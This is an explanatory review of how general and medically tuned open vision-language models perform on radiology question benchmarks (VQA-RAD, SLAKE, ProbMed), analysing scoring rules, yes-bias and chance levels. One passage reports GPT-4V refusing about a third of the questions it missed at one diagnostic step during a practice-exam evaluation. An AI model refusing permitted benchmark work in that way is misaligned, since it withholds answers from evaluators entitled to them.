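# Do general-purpose open vision-language models transfer to medical imaging? Evidence from questions on modality, organ, abnormality and position

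## Open vision-language models, medical tuning and the question categories

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. If a user gives it a photograph of a street and asks how many cars are in it, it replies with a number. An open model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download and run. Developers often call such a model open-source even when they don't release its training data. The widely used open families (LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL, Gemma) were trained mostly on everyday images and web text, but they also accept medical images such as chest X-rays. Hospitals have a practical reason to try them because an open model can run on the hospital's own computers, so patients' images need not leave the building.

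The quality of a model's answers depends a great deal on the question. "Is this a CT scan?" and "Where is the lesion?" can be about the same image but require very different abilities. Researchers also disagree about how much a model gains from medical tuning, which is further training on medical images and text. A general model has not had this training. The general model that a medically tuned model started from is called its base model.

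### How a scan becomes an answer

Suppose a user uploads one slice of an abdominal CT and types "Is this a CT scan?" The easiest model to follow is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. The slice goes first to the vision encoder, a network that divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match images with captions. The language part of the model cannot use these lists yet, because they do not have the form in which it represents words. A connecting layer fixes that by multiplying them by a matrix:

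H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, W is the matrix, and H is a sequence of "visual tokens", each a list of numbers the same length as the list that represents a word. The tokens for the scan's patches and the words of the question now form one sequence.

The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the CT question, the first token almost determines the answer, which is yes if "Yes" is more probable than "No". But "Yes" could be more probable even without the scan, because people mostly ask this question about CT scans. Some researchers therefore run text-only tests with the image removed.

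*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats LLaVA as the minimal template for this kind of assistant. Newer models keep its three parts and enlarge them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL has a small multi-layer network where the first LLaVA had a single matrix. Google's Gemma 3 uses the SigLIP encoder, which accepts images of 896 by 896 pixels.

Medical scans, unlike photographs, may need their range of values reduced before a model can use them. A CT scanner records density on a scale of thousands of values, but the encoder distinguishes only 256 levels of brightness in each colour channel. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes Google's solution, in which the red channel carries almost the whole density range, the green channel carries soft tissue, and the blue channel carries a narrow band in which bleeding inside the skull stands out. Many test images are ordinary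 picture files, for which someone had already chosen the visible range before a model was given them.

### What medical tuning changes

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 web images with captions. In the second, called instruction tuning, they adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. The images showed everyday scenes, such as people trying to fit their luggage into an SUV.

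In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft argued that a model trained this way behaves like a layperson when shown a biomedical image, and either declines to answer or makes something up. They repeated both stages with medical material, using 600,000 figures and captions from PubMed Central, the public archive of biomedical papers, and then 60,000 instruction examples that GPT-4 again wrote from text alone. Both stages together took under 15 hours on eight graphics processors. On a chat test that GPT-4 graded, plain LLaVA scored 36.1. The score fell to 23.3 after the caption stage, because training only on describing figures makes a model less likely to answer questions, and rose to 50.2 after the instruction stage.

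The vision encoder stayed unchanged throughout, so later stages could not recover any detail it dropped. Google did retrain the encoder for MedGemma, its medical version of Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs to help it register subtle differences. All but about 635,000 of these pairs used microscope image patches of tissue, so radiology made up only a small share. They then trained the language part further and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For version 1.5, they left the encoder unchanged and trained the language part on new data, including whole CT and MRI volumes.

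Two well-known medical models are built on Qwen2.5-VL. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025), mostly at Alibaba, trained *Lingshu* in three stages. They first trained the encoder and the connecting layer on short captions, then trained the whole model on longer captions, and finished with instruction tuning. They collected 3.75 million medical samples from open sources and synthesised another 1.3 million. *OctoMed*, by Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses only instruction tuning, on over 8 million examples, 3.7 million of which include an image. Most examples include a chain of reasoning generated by a larger model, and the developers kept only chains that ended in the right answer.

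These teams disagree about the value of reinforcement learning. Google's developers found that it generalised better than plain fine-tuning on images and used it for all their final image training. Xu and colleagues tried it on Lingshu with 100,000 examples, and the average score stayed flat, with VQA-RAD up 0.4 points and SLAKE down 0.6. They hypothesise that it improved the model's verbal reasoning but not the encoder's ability to capture fine visual detail. "Medically tuned" models are therefore trained in quite different ways, and a result for LLaVA-Med is weak evidence about MedGemma.

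The effect of tuning can be measured by comparing a tuned model with its base. In *MMBU*, a large biomedical benchmark, D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) compare LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med, Gemma 3 with MedGemma, and Qwen2.5-VL with both Lingshu and OctoMed. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Med are not closely matched. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), who compare 14 pairs in *MedProb*, leave out the later LLaVA-Med version 1.5 because they include only pairs that share a language backbone and a vision encoder. The label "general" is also imprecise. Xu and colleagues note that the InternVL models, usually classed as general, were trained on a great deal of medical material.

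### VQA-RAD and SLAKE

Most comparisons rest on two small sets of radiology questions. The older one is VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) presented in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. Fifteen medical students and fellows who had finished their core clinical rotations volunteered to look at images from MedPix, a public archive of teaching cases, and write down what they would ask a colleague. Only one of them was going into radiology. The dataset has 315 images, each from a different patient, split about evenly between head, chest and abdomen. Of its 3,515 questions, 1,515 are original, 733 are paraphrases, and 1,267 restate the same content using templates. The usual test set has 451 questions, of which 300 are originals and 151 are paraphrases.

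The VQA-RAD test set shares nearly all its images with the training set because Lau and colleagues split the data by question, not by image. By Li and colleagues' count, 313 of the 315 images occur in training and 203 in the test, so at least 201 of the 203 test images also appear in training. A medically tuned model that used VQA-RAD for training has therefore already been trained on nearly every test image, an advantage that a general model never trained on VQA-RAD lacks. Google's MedGemma team switched to a different split for this reason, as did *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026).

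*SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) is a larger and tidier dataset, with 642 images (282 CT slices, 181 MRI slices and 179 chest X-rays) and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese. Experienced doctors produced the questions by accepting, amending or rewriting candidates listed for each body part. The dataset is split by image, with 96 images for testing, and English-language studies use 1,061 test questions. Some of these require knowledge that no scan contains, such as what an organ does, so the creators supplied a database of medical facts. They also balanced the answers by pairing a question like "Is this a study of the abdomen?" equally often with abdominal and other images.

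### What the questions ask about

Both datasets label each question by type, with eleven types in VQA-RAD and ten in SLAKE. The five categories that matter most here are also the five in ProbMed, the test Yan, He and colleagues (2024) built for *Worse than Random?*. The first four examples below come from the copy of SLAKE on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the last comes from Lau and colleagues.

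| Category | Example | VQA-RAD test questions | SLAKE test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality (kind of scan) | "What modality is used to take this image?" CT | 15 | 217 |
| Organ | "What is the main organ in the image?" Lung | 2 | 454 |
| Abnormality | "Does the lung look normal?" No | 24 | 221 |
| Condition or finding | "What diseases are included in the picture?" Lung cancer | 79 | no separate type |
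| Position | "Is the mass on the left or right?" | 3 | 390 |

The SLAKE column counts questions in both languages, so an English-only test has roughly half as many. The VQA-RAD column covers the 180 original questions with fixed answers, and its counts are calculated from the percentages Lau and colleagues report for each type. Its 79 "presence" questions include some about normal structures. With only two organ questions, one wrong answer lowers the score by 50 points. Even with 24 abnormality questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, which is wider than many of the disputed gaps between models.

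The mix of question types also affects the overall score. Presence questions make up 44% of those 180 in VQA-RAD. In SLAKE, organ questions are the largest group at 22%, and only 11% are about abnormality. A model that names organs well but misses disease will therefore score higher on SLAKE than on VQA-RAD. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* describes an older set, VQA-Med 2019, which avoids this problem by having 125 questions each on modality, imaging plane, organ and abnormality.

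The size of the visual evidence may partly explain why the question categories differ in difficulty. MedGemma turns each 896-pixel image into 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square of about 56 by 56 pixels. The signs of a chest CT (a bright ring of ribs, dark lungs, the oval outline of a body in cross-section) spread over most of those squares, and a model can lose many of them and still get the modality and organ right. A nodule 10 millimetres across, on a slice that spans 36 centimetres, is about 25 pixels wide and fills perhaps a sixth of one square. Encoders do mix information between neighbouring patches, which reduces the problem, and Google's team found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well at half the resolution. Resolution is probably only part of the explanation, because the model must also have learned that such a grey spot matters, and everyday photographs do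 not teach that.

In standard views of the chest and abdomen, the patient's left side appears on the viewer's right, so a model answering a position question can find the mass and still name the wrong side. Difficulty also varies within each category. Among modality questions, for example, telling one type of MRI sequence from another is much harder than telling CT from X-ray.

### Scores, guessing and the two meanings of transfer

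A closed question offers fixed answers, and in VQA-RAD 92% of the closed questions are yes/no. An open question needs a free-text reply, so scoring it requires a rule for what counts as correct. Suppose the reference answer is "CT" and the model writes "The image is an abdominal CT scan". Li and colleagues' rule, which checks how many of the reference words appear in the reply, gives full marks. Google's tokenised F1, which also penalises surplus words, gives 0.25 if every word counts. An exact-match rule gives zero. Xu and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge the reply. These different rules are one reason why published figures differ. The first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, for example, scores 49.9 on VQA-RAD in Google's table and 72.5 in Xu and colleagues', which uses a different rule and different test questions.

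In zero-shot testing, the model has not trained on the benchmark's own examples. LLaVA-Med answered 52% of SLAKE's closed questions correctly zero-shot, and 85% after Li and colleagues trained it on SLAKE. D'Cunha and colleagues warn that developers often include the training parts of these benchmarks in their medical tuning data, so a test can easily stop being zero-shot without anyone noticing. MedGemma's training included material from both benchmarks.

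Any score needs to be compared with chance level, which is what random guessing would score under the same scoring rule. Chance level is 50% for balanced yes/no questions, 25% for questions with four options, and close to zero for open questions. ProbMed's paired scoring gives credit only when the model accepts a true statement and also rejects a matching false one, so random guessing scores 25% and a model that always says yes scores zero. Scores should also be compared with those from always giving the same answer. On VQA-RAD's closed questions, always answering "yes" scores 42.8% and always answering "no" scores 48.9%. In 2018, Lau and colleagues tested a system trained only on everyday photographs, which scored 44.4% and gave answers such as "clock" and "banana" to open questions.

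That system did not transfer to radiology. For modern models, "transfer" can mean either that a general model does well on medical images without medical training or that it does as well as a medically tuned model. Either can be true without the other. On SLAKE's closed questions, zero-shot LLaVA nearly matched zero-shot LLaVA-Med (50.2% against 52.2%), but both were close to chance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.2% on SLAKE as a whole, far above chance but 16 points below Lingshu, a medically tuned model derived from it.

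There are three views of the evidence. The first is that general models recognise the scan but not the disease, and need medical tuning to improve further. The second is that strong general models already transfer, and medical tuning adds little consistent benefit. The third is that we cannot tell from the usual scores which of the first two is right, because those scores do not measure whether a model uses the image at all.

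## The case that general models recognise the scan but not the disease

The first view rests largely on one study, *Worse than Random?*, which Yan and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They asked twelve models ProbMed's yes/no questions. The strongest models identified the kind of scan almost every time but did badly on questions about what was wrong with the patient and where. Xin Eric Wang, one of the four researchers, wrote on X that the models "are even worse than random" in medical image diagnosis, according to VentureBeat's *Embarrassingly simple probe finds AI in medical image diagnosis worse than random*.

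The claim that models recognise the scan better than the disease holds up well for the strongest models, but the claim about randomness mostly does not, as some arithmetic shows.

Of the twelve models, the nine open ones date from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest of the three proprietary ones, GPT-4o, is from May 2024. In May 2026, the leaderboard in UCSB-AI's public repository, *ProbMed*, still listed nothing newer. ProbMed's published scores therefore cover only models older than Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3.

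### How ProbMed questions a model

ProbMed has 6,303 images and 57,132 questions, about nine per image. Most of the images (4,543) come from MedICaT, a collection of figures and captions from open-access biomedical papers. The other 1,760 are frontal chest X-rays from the public dataset ChestX-ray14, half of them healthy. To establish what each image shows, Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract findings and their locations from the MedICaT captions. For ChestX-ray14, they used a program to turn the boxes marking abnormalities into phrases such as "lower left".

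Templates then turned each fact into a question whose answer is yes. For each of these, the researchers added a question whose answer is no, by swapping in a randomly chosen wrong organ, kind of scan, finding or location. A copy of the questions on Hugging Face includes the replies of one unnamed model. These are its nine replies about an abdominal CT with a large mass:

| Category | True statement | Reply | False statement | Reply |
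|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | It is a CT scan | Yes | It is an MRI | Yes |
| Organ | It shows an abdomen | Yes | It shows a chest | No |
| Abnormality | The abdomen is abnormal | No | (not asked) | |
| Condition | A large mass is present | No | A renal cyst is present | No |
| Position | The mass is in the terminal ileum and caecum | Yes | The mass is in the right side of the abdomen | Yes |

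Five of the nine replies are right, but only the organ pair earns credit under paired scoring. The model also contradicted itself by denying that there was a mass and then agreeing about where it was.

The last row shows a problem with the test. The caecum, where the large bowel begins, normally lies on the right side of the abdomen, so the "false" statement is probably true and the model probably lost the pair for a correct reply. Random swapping will sometimes do this, and it also produces statements that are obviously false even without the scan. For example, one pair in the same copy asks whether a thickened stomach wall is present "in the stomach" or "in the inside of the tumor". Yan and colleagues did not run a text-only test, so nobody knows how many pairs a model could get right from the wording alone.

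Yan and colleagues hired a medical postdoc and a medical graduate student to review 100 of the 6,303 image records and the 1,090 questions made from them. The reviewers judged 94% of the records and 97.79% of the questions correct, which leaves about 24 bad questions. Removing these questions changed GPT-4o's score on the sample from 55.63% to 55.59%. This error rate is too low to explain position scores of 24% and below, though 100 images is a small sample for a dataset with twelve combinations of organ and scan type.

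### Scores by category

The table shows the share of images for which each model earned credit. The chance levels come from the paper, and two of them are doubtful.

| Model | Modality | Organ | Abnormality | Condition | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance, as printed* | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 32.1 |
| **General, open** | | | | | | |
| LLaVA-v1 | 25.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 19.3 |
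| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7.0 | 80.3 | 45.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 25.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.3 | 77.0 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 8.0 | 27.7 |
| **Medically tuned, open** | | | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 5.7 | 34.4 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 56.1 | 68.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 11.7 | 40.2 |
| CheXagent | 37.3 | 33.8 | 73.3 | 28.5 | 7.5 | 30.6 |
| BiomedGPT | 60.3 | 46.8 | 50.3 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| Med-Flamingo | 44.4 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 5.7 | 35.7 |
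| RadFM | 83.7 | 41.0 | 60.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 41.0 |
| **General, proprietary** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 68.1 | 61.8 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o fits the first view. It is nearly perfect on modality, decent on organ, and weak on everything about disease. The other two proprietary models are similar: GPT-4V scores 93% on modality and 22% on position, and Gemini Pro scores 96% and 18%.

The open models' results are much less consistent. LLaVA-v1.6 has the best organ score of all twelve models but gets only 7% on modality and 1% on position. RadFM, trained on a large collection of radiology scans, does much better on modality (84%) than on organ (41%). CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, has the best abnormality score of the twelve (73%) but is near the bottom on organ (34%). LLaVA-Med-v1 scores below LLaVA-v1 overall despite its medical training. MiniGPT-v2, a general model, beats four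 of the six medically tuned models on position.

The overall score partly obscures this difference because it weights each category by the number of images scored. A calculation from the paper's counts puts modality and organ at about 46% of the weight and abnormality at only 8%. A model can therefore get most of the way to GPT-4o's overall score of 55.6% by recognising the modality and organ.

LLaVA-v1.6's row is the strangest. A model that can tell a brain from an abdomen should also be able to tell an X-ray from an MRI at least some of the time, since the two look at least as different. Its 7% on modality is far below chance, so random guessing can't explain it.

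### How a model can score below a coin

Take all the true-false pairs in one category. Let b be the share of pairs where the model gets both answers right, and w the share where it gets both wrong. In the remaining pairs it gets one of the two right, so its average accuracy over single questions is

A = b + (1 − b − w)/2 = (1 + b − w)/2

For a coin flip, b and w are both 25%, so A is 50%. A model that answers yes 95% of the time, whatever the image shows, accepts the true statement with probability 0.95 and rejects the false one with probability 0.05, so b = 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. It gets both wrong equally often, so A is again 50%. Neither the coin nor the model uses the image, yet the paired score is 25% for the coin and under 5% for the model.

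The difference between them is yes bias, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the image. Paired scoring lowers the score for this bias, as it should, because a tool that finds pneumonia in everybody is useless. But a score below the 25% expected from random guessing is a sign of lopsided answering and does not show that the model has less information than a random guesser.

The appendix to the 2025 version gives A and b for most models and each of the twelve groups of images, so we can work out w = 1 + b − 2A. On the modality questions for brain CT, LLaVA-v1.6 has an average accuracy of 55.37% and a paired score of 10.74%, so w = 1 + 0.1074 − 1.1074 = 0. Of 270 pairs, it got 29 completely right, 241 half right and none completely wrong. This is close to the result of a model that always gives the same answer, which would get every pair half right.

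LLaVA-v1.6 got 29 pairs completely right and none completely wrong. If it had answered no at random, the two counts would have been about equal, so the 29 to 0 split is not luck. The same calculation gives about 222 pairs right and 4 wrong out of 3,120 on chest X-rays, and 99 right and none wrong on brain MRI. A bias towards particular words such as "CT" cannot explain this, because it happens on all three kinds of scan. MiniGPT-v2, which scored 3% on modality, got about 154 pairs right and none wrong on chest X-rays. Both general models could therefore distinguish the kinds of scan to some degree, and their scores mostly reflect how rarely they answered no.

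LLaVA-v1's score on chest X-rays can be used to check that the answer it repeats is yes. A scan with no abnormality has no true finding to ask about, so it gets one false statement about a condition and no true one. "No" is therefore the right answer slightly more often than "yes" across the dataset, by 1,126 questions, one for each normal image. Of these images, 974 are chest X-rays, or 31% of the chest X-rays that the researchers scored. A model that always answers yes would get half the condition questions right on the abnormal X-rays and none on the normal ones, for an average of 34.4%, while one that always answers no would average 65.6%. LLaVA-v1 averages 34.41%, which matches the score for always answering yes.

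The abnormality questions are unpaired and half of them have the answer yes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. LLaVA-v1 and Med-Flamingo both score 50% in all twelve groups, which guessing would almost never produce. They apparently never varied their answer, so their 50.0 in the table does not show whether they can recognise an abnormal scan.

Paired scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. On brain CT, LLaVA-Med-v1 has a higher paired score than LLaVA-v1 (11.9% against zero) but a lower average accuracy (40.7% against 46.6%). Medical training seems to have made the answers on these scans more varied without making them more accurate. LLaVA-Med-v1's higher paired score on the condition category (20.8% against 0.4%) may therefore not reflect better medical knowledge.

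Averages well below 50% need a different explanation. Some of them probably measure how well a model follows instructions. LLaVA-v1.6 averages 30.8% on condition questions for brain CT, while answering yes every time would get about 47%. The scoring script in eric-ai-lab's *ProbMed*, an earlier copy of the team's repository, gives credit only if the reply contains "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter, or is just the word itself. A model that describes the scan instead of answering can therefore get zero on both halves of a pair. The script also matches those letters anywhere in the reply, so one that begins "Normal" or "Nodules" counts as a no.

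### Is "worse than random" right?

For position questions, the paper prints a chance level of 36.48%. This can't be right, because position questions always come in pairs and the chance level for a pair is 25%. The condition category is a little more complicated because a normal image has only its one false statement, which a coin gets right half the time. With 1,126 normal images out of 6,303, a coin would get at most

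0.179 × 50% + 0.821 × 25% ≈ 29.5%

and the paper prints 35.67%. Neither version of the paper explains where the higher figures come from, and the scoring script does not compute them.

The true chance levels are probably lower still, because many images have more than one finding. In the 2024 version of the paper, Yan and colleagues wrote that an image counts as correct only if the model answers every question in the category correctly, but in the 2025 version they wrote that they average over the findings in an image. CheXagent scores 28.52% on condition and 7.48% on position in both versions, which would be very unlikely if the rule had changed. The script in eric-ai-lab's repository uses the all-or-nothing rule, under which random guessing gets an image with two findings right only one time in sixteen.

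This matters most for the strongest models. GPT-4o's 29.3% on condition and 24.1% on position are well under the printed chance levels but about equal to the corrected upper limits. GPT-4V's 35.2% on condition is above its corrected limit. Across the twelve groups of images, GPT-4o's average accuracy on single questions ranges from 55% to 69% for condition and from 60% to 71% for position. These scores are too low for a doctor to rely on, but they are all above the 50% expected from random guessing.

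The open models come closer to justifying the title's "worse than random". All nine score below 12% on position, far below even a corrected chance level, though much of that shortfall comes from a bias towards answering yes. MiniGPT-v2's average accuracy on position stays between 49% and 54% in every group, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5's is between 51% and 57% in all but one, so "about as good as random" would be a more accurate description of these models.

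Yan and colleagues also emphasise the fall in scores from average accuracy to paired scoring. The fall averages 27.78 points across the twelve models, close to the 25 points that random guessing would produce. VentureBeat reported an average drop of 42% from the first version of the study. The difference may arise because the script in the repository measures the fall from accuracy on the true statements alone, and a model that answers yes to everything gets all of those right.

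MediConfusion, a test from the University of Southern California, supports the harsher reading. Models answer the same question about two images that require different answers, so repeating an answer never gets a pair right. The images look clearly different to people but were chosen because the models' encoders tend to confuse them. According to USC (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro got 19.89% of pairs right, against 25% for random guessing, and chose the same option for both images in 58.52% of pairs. It therefore gave different answers in about 41% of pairs and was right in just under half of those. Its answers on these hard images were close to random, with some bias towards repeating the same option. This shows that strong models can fail to distinguish images that look clearly different to people, but the test doesn't measure how common such images are in a hospital.

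A smaller paired test in the ProbMed study produced a different ranking. The researchers took 118 questions from VQA-RAD whose answer is yes and had medical experts write a matching question for each, with the answer no. MiniGPT-v2 got 46.6% of these pairs right, more than any medically tuned model and more than GPT-4V or Gemini Pro. LLaVA-Med-v1.5, the second-best open model on ProbMed, got 15.3%, and LLaVA-Med-v1 got 3.4%, or four pairs. According to the 2024 version of the paper, many of the added questions just negate the original, so the test largely measures whether a model contradicts itself. The ranking changes so much between the two sets of yes/no questions that it is hard to draw a conclusion from it about medical knowledge.

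### Chest X-rays and the specialist model

Half of ProbMed's images (3,178) are chest X-rays, so a model that handles those well can get a respectable category score while failing on nearly everything else. Med-Flamingo gets 81% of modality pairs right on chest X-rays, 4% on brain CT and less than 1% on brain MRI. BiomedGPT gets 86% of organ pairs right on chest X-rays and 1% on abdominal X-rays. GPT-4o's modality score, by contrast, is at least 87% in every group. Med-Flamingo's overall modality score of 44% in the table therefore mostly reflects its results on chest X-rays and doesn't show that it recognises scans in general.

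The imbalance is worst for abnormality questions. The researchers evidently asked one about every normal image and an equal number of abnormal ones, and normal images are rare in published figures. As a result, 1,948 of the 2,251 abnormality questions concern chest X-rays. Only 34 of the 270 brain CTs have an abnormality question, and spine CT has two questions in all. The abnormality questions can show which models separate healthy from unhealthy chest X-rays, but very little about any other kind of scan.

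CheXagent's results are the study's best evidence that specialised training can supply what general models lack, but only within a narrow range. Its developers trained it only on chest X-rays, and it gets 76.6% of the abnormality questions right on those, the best of any model (GPT-4o gets 62%). It also has the best condition score on chest X-rays, at 42.8%. On every group of CT and MRI scans, however, its abnormality score is between 47% and 53%. Its chest X-ray scores may also be confounded, because ChestX-ray14 is a public dataset that developers of chest X-ray models commonly use, and Yan and colleagues don't report whether CheXagent had trained on any of the test images.

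They do argue that CheXagent's expertise carries over to other scans of the chest. It scores about 4 points higher at identifying conditions in the chest than in other organs on CT, and about 3 points higher on MRI. The MRI comparison includes only 40 chest images, so 3 points is roughly one image. The CT comparison includes 548 chest scans, but CheXagent scores 18.6% on them, slightly below Med-Flamingo, which doesn't specialise in the chest.

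CheXagent's organ scores could come from taking every image for a chest. It gets 73% of organ pairs right on chest CT and 75% on chest MRI, but none on brain CT or brain MRI. A model that took every image for a chest would do well on chest scans. Shown a brain, it would answer no when asked about a brain and yes when asked about a chest, getting both halves of the pair wrong. CheXagent gets both halves wrong on more than half of the brain scans, although replies that the script could not score may account for some of these. Oddly, its organ score on chest X-rays is only 40%, but it never gets both halves wrong there, so the low score probably comes from yes bias.

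### What goes wrong, and whether vision is to blame

Yan and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro in the order a doctor might work. They scored each step only on images where the model had got the earlier steps right. GPT-4V answered 66% of the abnormality questions correctly and Gemini Pro 67%, on scans where each had correctly named the modality and organ. About a third of GPT-4V's errors at this step were refusals to answer, even though the researchers' script told it to act as a medical student sitting a practice exam.

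At the next step, naming the condition, GPT-4V scored 37% and Gemini Pro 40%. GPT-4V erred somewhat more often by denying a finding that was present (52% of its errors) than by accepting one that was absent (42%). Gemini Pro, by contrast, accepted false findings in 60% of its errors. On position, it scored 26%, and 77% of its errors came from accepting false locations. So small open models are not the only ones biased towards answering yes.

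The table of errors also has a row for GPT-4V on position, but it is unreliable because four of its numbers are identical to Gemini Pro's in the condition rows and were evidently copied into the wrong place. The analysis does not cover open models.

In one experiment, five open models and GPT-4o each described the image in their own words, then received that description together with the question. This raised accuracy by 6.51 points on average. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, close to GPT-4o's score of 55.60% without a description, while GPT-4o lost 3.55 points. In a second run, the open models received descriptions written by GPT-4o instead of their own, and scored on average 9.44 points higher than they had originally.

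Yan and colleagues conclude that poor visual understanding is the main limitation of the open models. They reason that if better descriptions lead to better answers, the models' own vision must have been the weak part.

The first run doesn't fit this conclusion well. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 gained 14 points with the same image, the same encoder and no outside help, so it already had what it needed for those extra answers but hadn't used it when asked a direct yes/no question. Better descriptions from GPT-4o added only about 3 points to the average gain. If the 6.51-point average includes GPT-4o's own loss, which the paper doesn't make clear, the five open models gained about 8.5 points from their own descriptions, and GPT-4o's descriptions added less than one more.

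GPT-4o's descriptions don't isolate vision either. A description that mentions fluid around the lung gives the smaller model the diagnosis as well as the visual detail, so the second run combines better visual information with better medical knowledge. Control runs could have separated these effects by using a description of the wrong image, or one that left out any finding. If scores still rose, the gain would have come from reducing the model's tendency to answer yes. A more direct approach is to test what the encoder's output contains, without relying on the model's answers.

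A large part of the open models' deficit seems to come from how they respond to yes/no questions. Medical tuning could therefore raise a model's ProbMed score a good deal by changing how it answers, even if the model learned nothing new about disease. This does not show that the open models' vision is good. Their position scores are close to guessing by any measure, and a description in the model's own words cannot add detail that the encoder dropped.

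## The case that medical tuning supplies the missing skills

The people who build medical models attribute weak scores on disease to the training data. A model learns the distinctions that its training rewards, and training on everyday images seldom rewards the ones that matter in radiology. On an X-ray of a partly collapsed lung, for example, the main sign may be a faint line near the ribs. Training an encoder to match web images with captions penalizes it very little for ignoring that line, because hardly any captions mention it. Their proposed remedy is to train the model on a large number of scans paired with what specialists wrote about them.

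The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives much the same reason, and Google's developers chose their data accordingly. They picked about 55,000 CT slices and 48,000 MRI slices that radiology reports had linked to abnormal findings, and added 231,000 chest X-rays with their reports. To preserve the model's general abilities, they gave medical data only 2% of the weight when retraining the encoder and 10% when training the language part. They report that, on tests whose data they had not used in development, the model improved on the base Gemma 3 by 2.6–10% on questions about medical images and by 15.5–18.1% on identifying findings in chest X-rays.

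For MedGemma 1.5, the developers added 606,000 chest X-rays from a hospital system in India, 283,000 CT examples and 168,000 MRI examples, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. They also trained separate "teacher" models on the CT and MRI data. MedGemma then learned to reproduce the probabilities that the teachers assigned to each possible next token, a method called distillation.

Lingshu and OctoMed are medically tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and both beat it on SLAKE. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 62.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 74.2% for Lingshu and 78.4% for OctoMed.

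Gains like these don't prove that the models detect disease better. Training on medical questions also teaches a model how a benchmark words its answers, which answers are common and what format the scoring accepts. Learning these can raise its score even if it reads scans no better than before.

### Radiology text without extra images

Ha, Asaadi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison by question category in *Fusion of Domain-Adapted Vision and Language Models for Medical Visual Question Answering*. They built two models that differ only in the language part. One uses Bloomz, a general language model from 2022, and the other uses RadBloomz, a version of Bloomz trained further on hospital radiology reports.

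Both models have the same medical vision encoder and were trained on 1.64 million captioned medical images, then 186,000 questions about medical images, and finally the training set of SLAKE or VQA-RAD. Neither is therefore a general model, and the comparison between them isolates the effect of reading radiology reports.

| Category | SLAKE questions | Bloomz | RadBloomz | VQA-RAD questions | Bloomz | RadBloomz |
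|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 108 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Organ | 253 | 88.9 | 93.6 | 10 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Abnormality | 150 | 73.3 | 84.6 | 56 | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| Presence of a finding | none | | | 171 | 74.9 | 82.5 |
| Position | 186 | 67.2 | 87.6 | 61 | 72.1 | 70.5 |

On SLAKE, RadBloomz got 38 more position questions and 17 more abnormality questions right. If the questions were independent, the margins of error would be about 8 and 9 points, so both gains would probably be real. The true margins are wider because SLAKE's test questions share only 96 images.

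VQA-RAD gives much weaker support. Position accuracy fell by one question, from 44 right to 43. Organ accuracy doubled, but only from two right out of ten to four. A model whose true accuracy is 30% would get two or fewer right in 38% of ten-question tests and four or more in 35%, so one unchanged model could easily produce both results. The 95% confidence interval is 3% to 56% for two right and 12% to 74% for four.

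The gain on SLAKE can't come from a better encoder or from extra scans, since RadBloomz had neither. A model can learn from reports where findings tend to occur, for example that fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest in a standing patient. This is medical knowledge, but it would also help a model guess a position without using the image, and Ha and colleagues did not run a text-only test. With a different medical encoder, the overall advantage on SLAKE shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0.

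Modality scores can depend heavily on how answers are worded. The same kind of model gets every modality question right on SLAKE and fewer than half on VQA-RAD. Ha and colleagues replaced each reply with the most similar answer in the training set and then required it to match the reference, so "chest x-ray" counted as wrong where the reference was "x-ray". When a medical expert re-marked the answers, accuracy on VQA-RAD's open questions rose from 57.5% to 64.2%.

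Ha and colleagues also credit their medical pre-training with raising RadBloomz's score on VQA-RAD from 48.3% to 73.2%. However, part of that gain probably has nothing to do with medicine. The layer connecting the image encoder to the language model started from random weights, so without pre-training the model had only about 3,000 questions from which to learn to use images at all.

### Training on the benchmark's own questions

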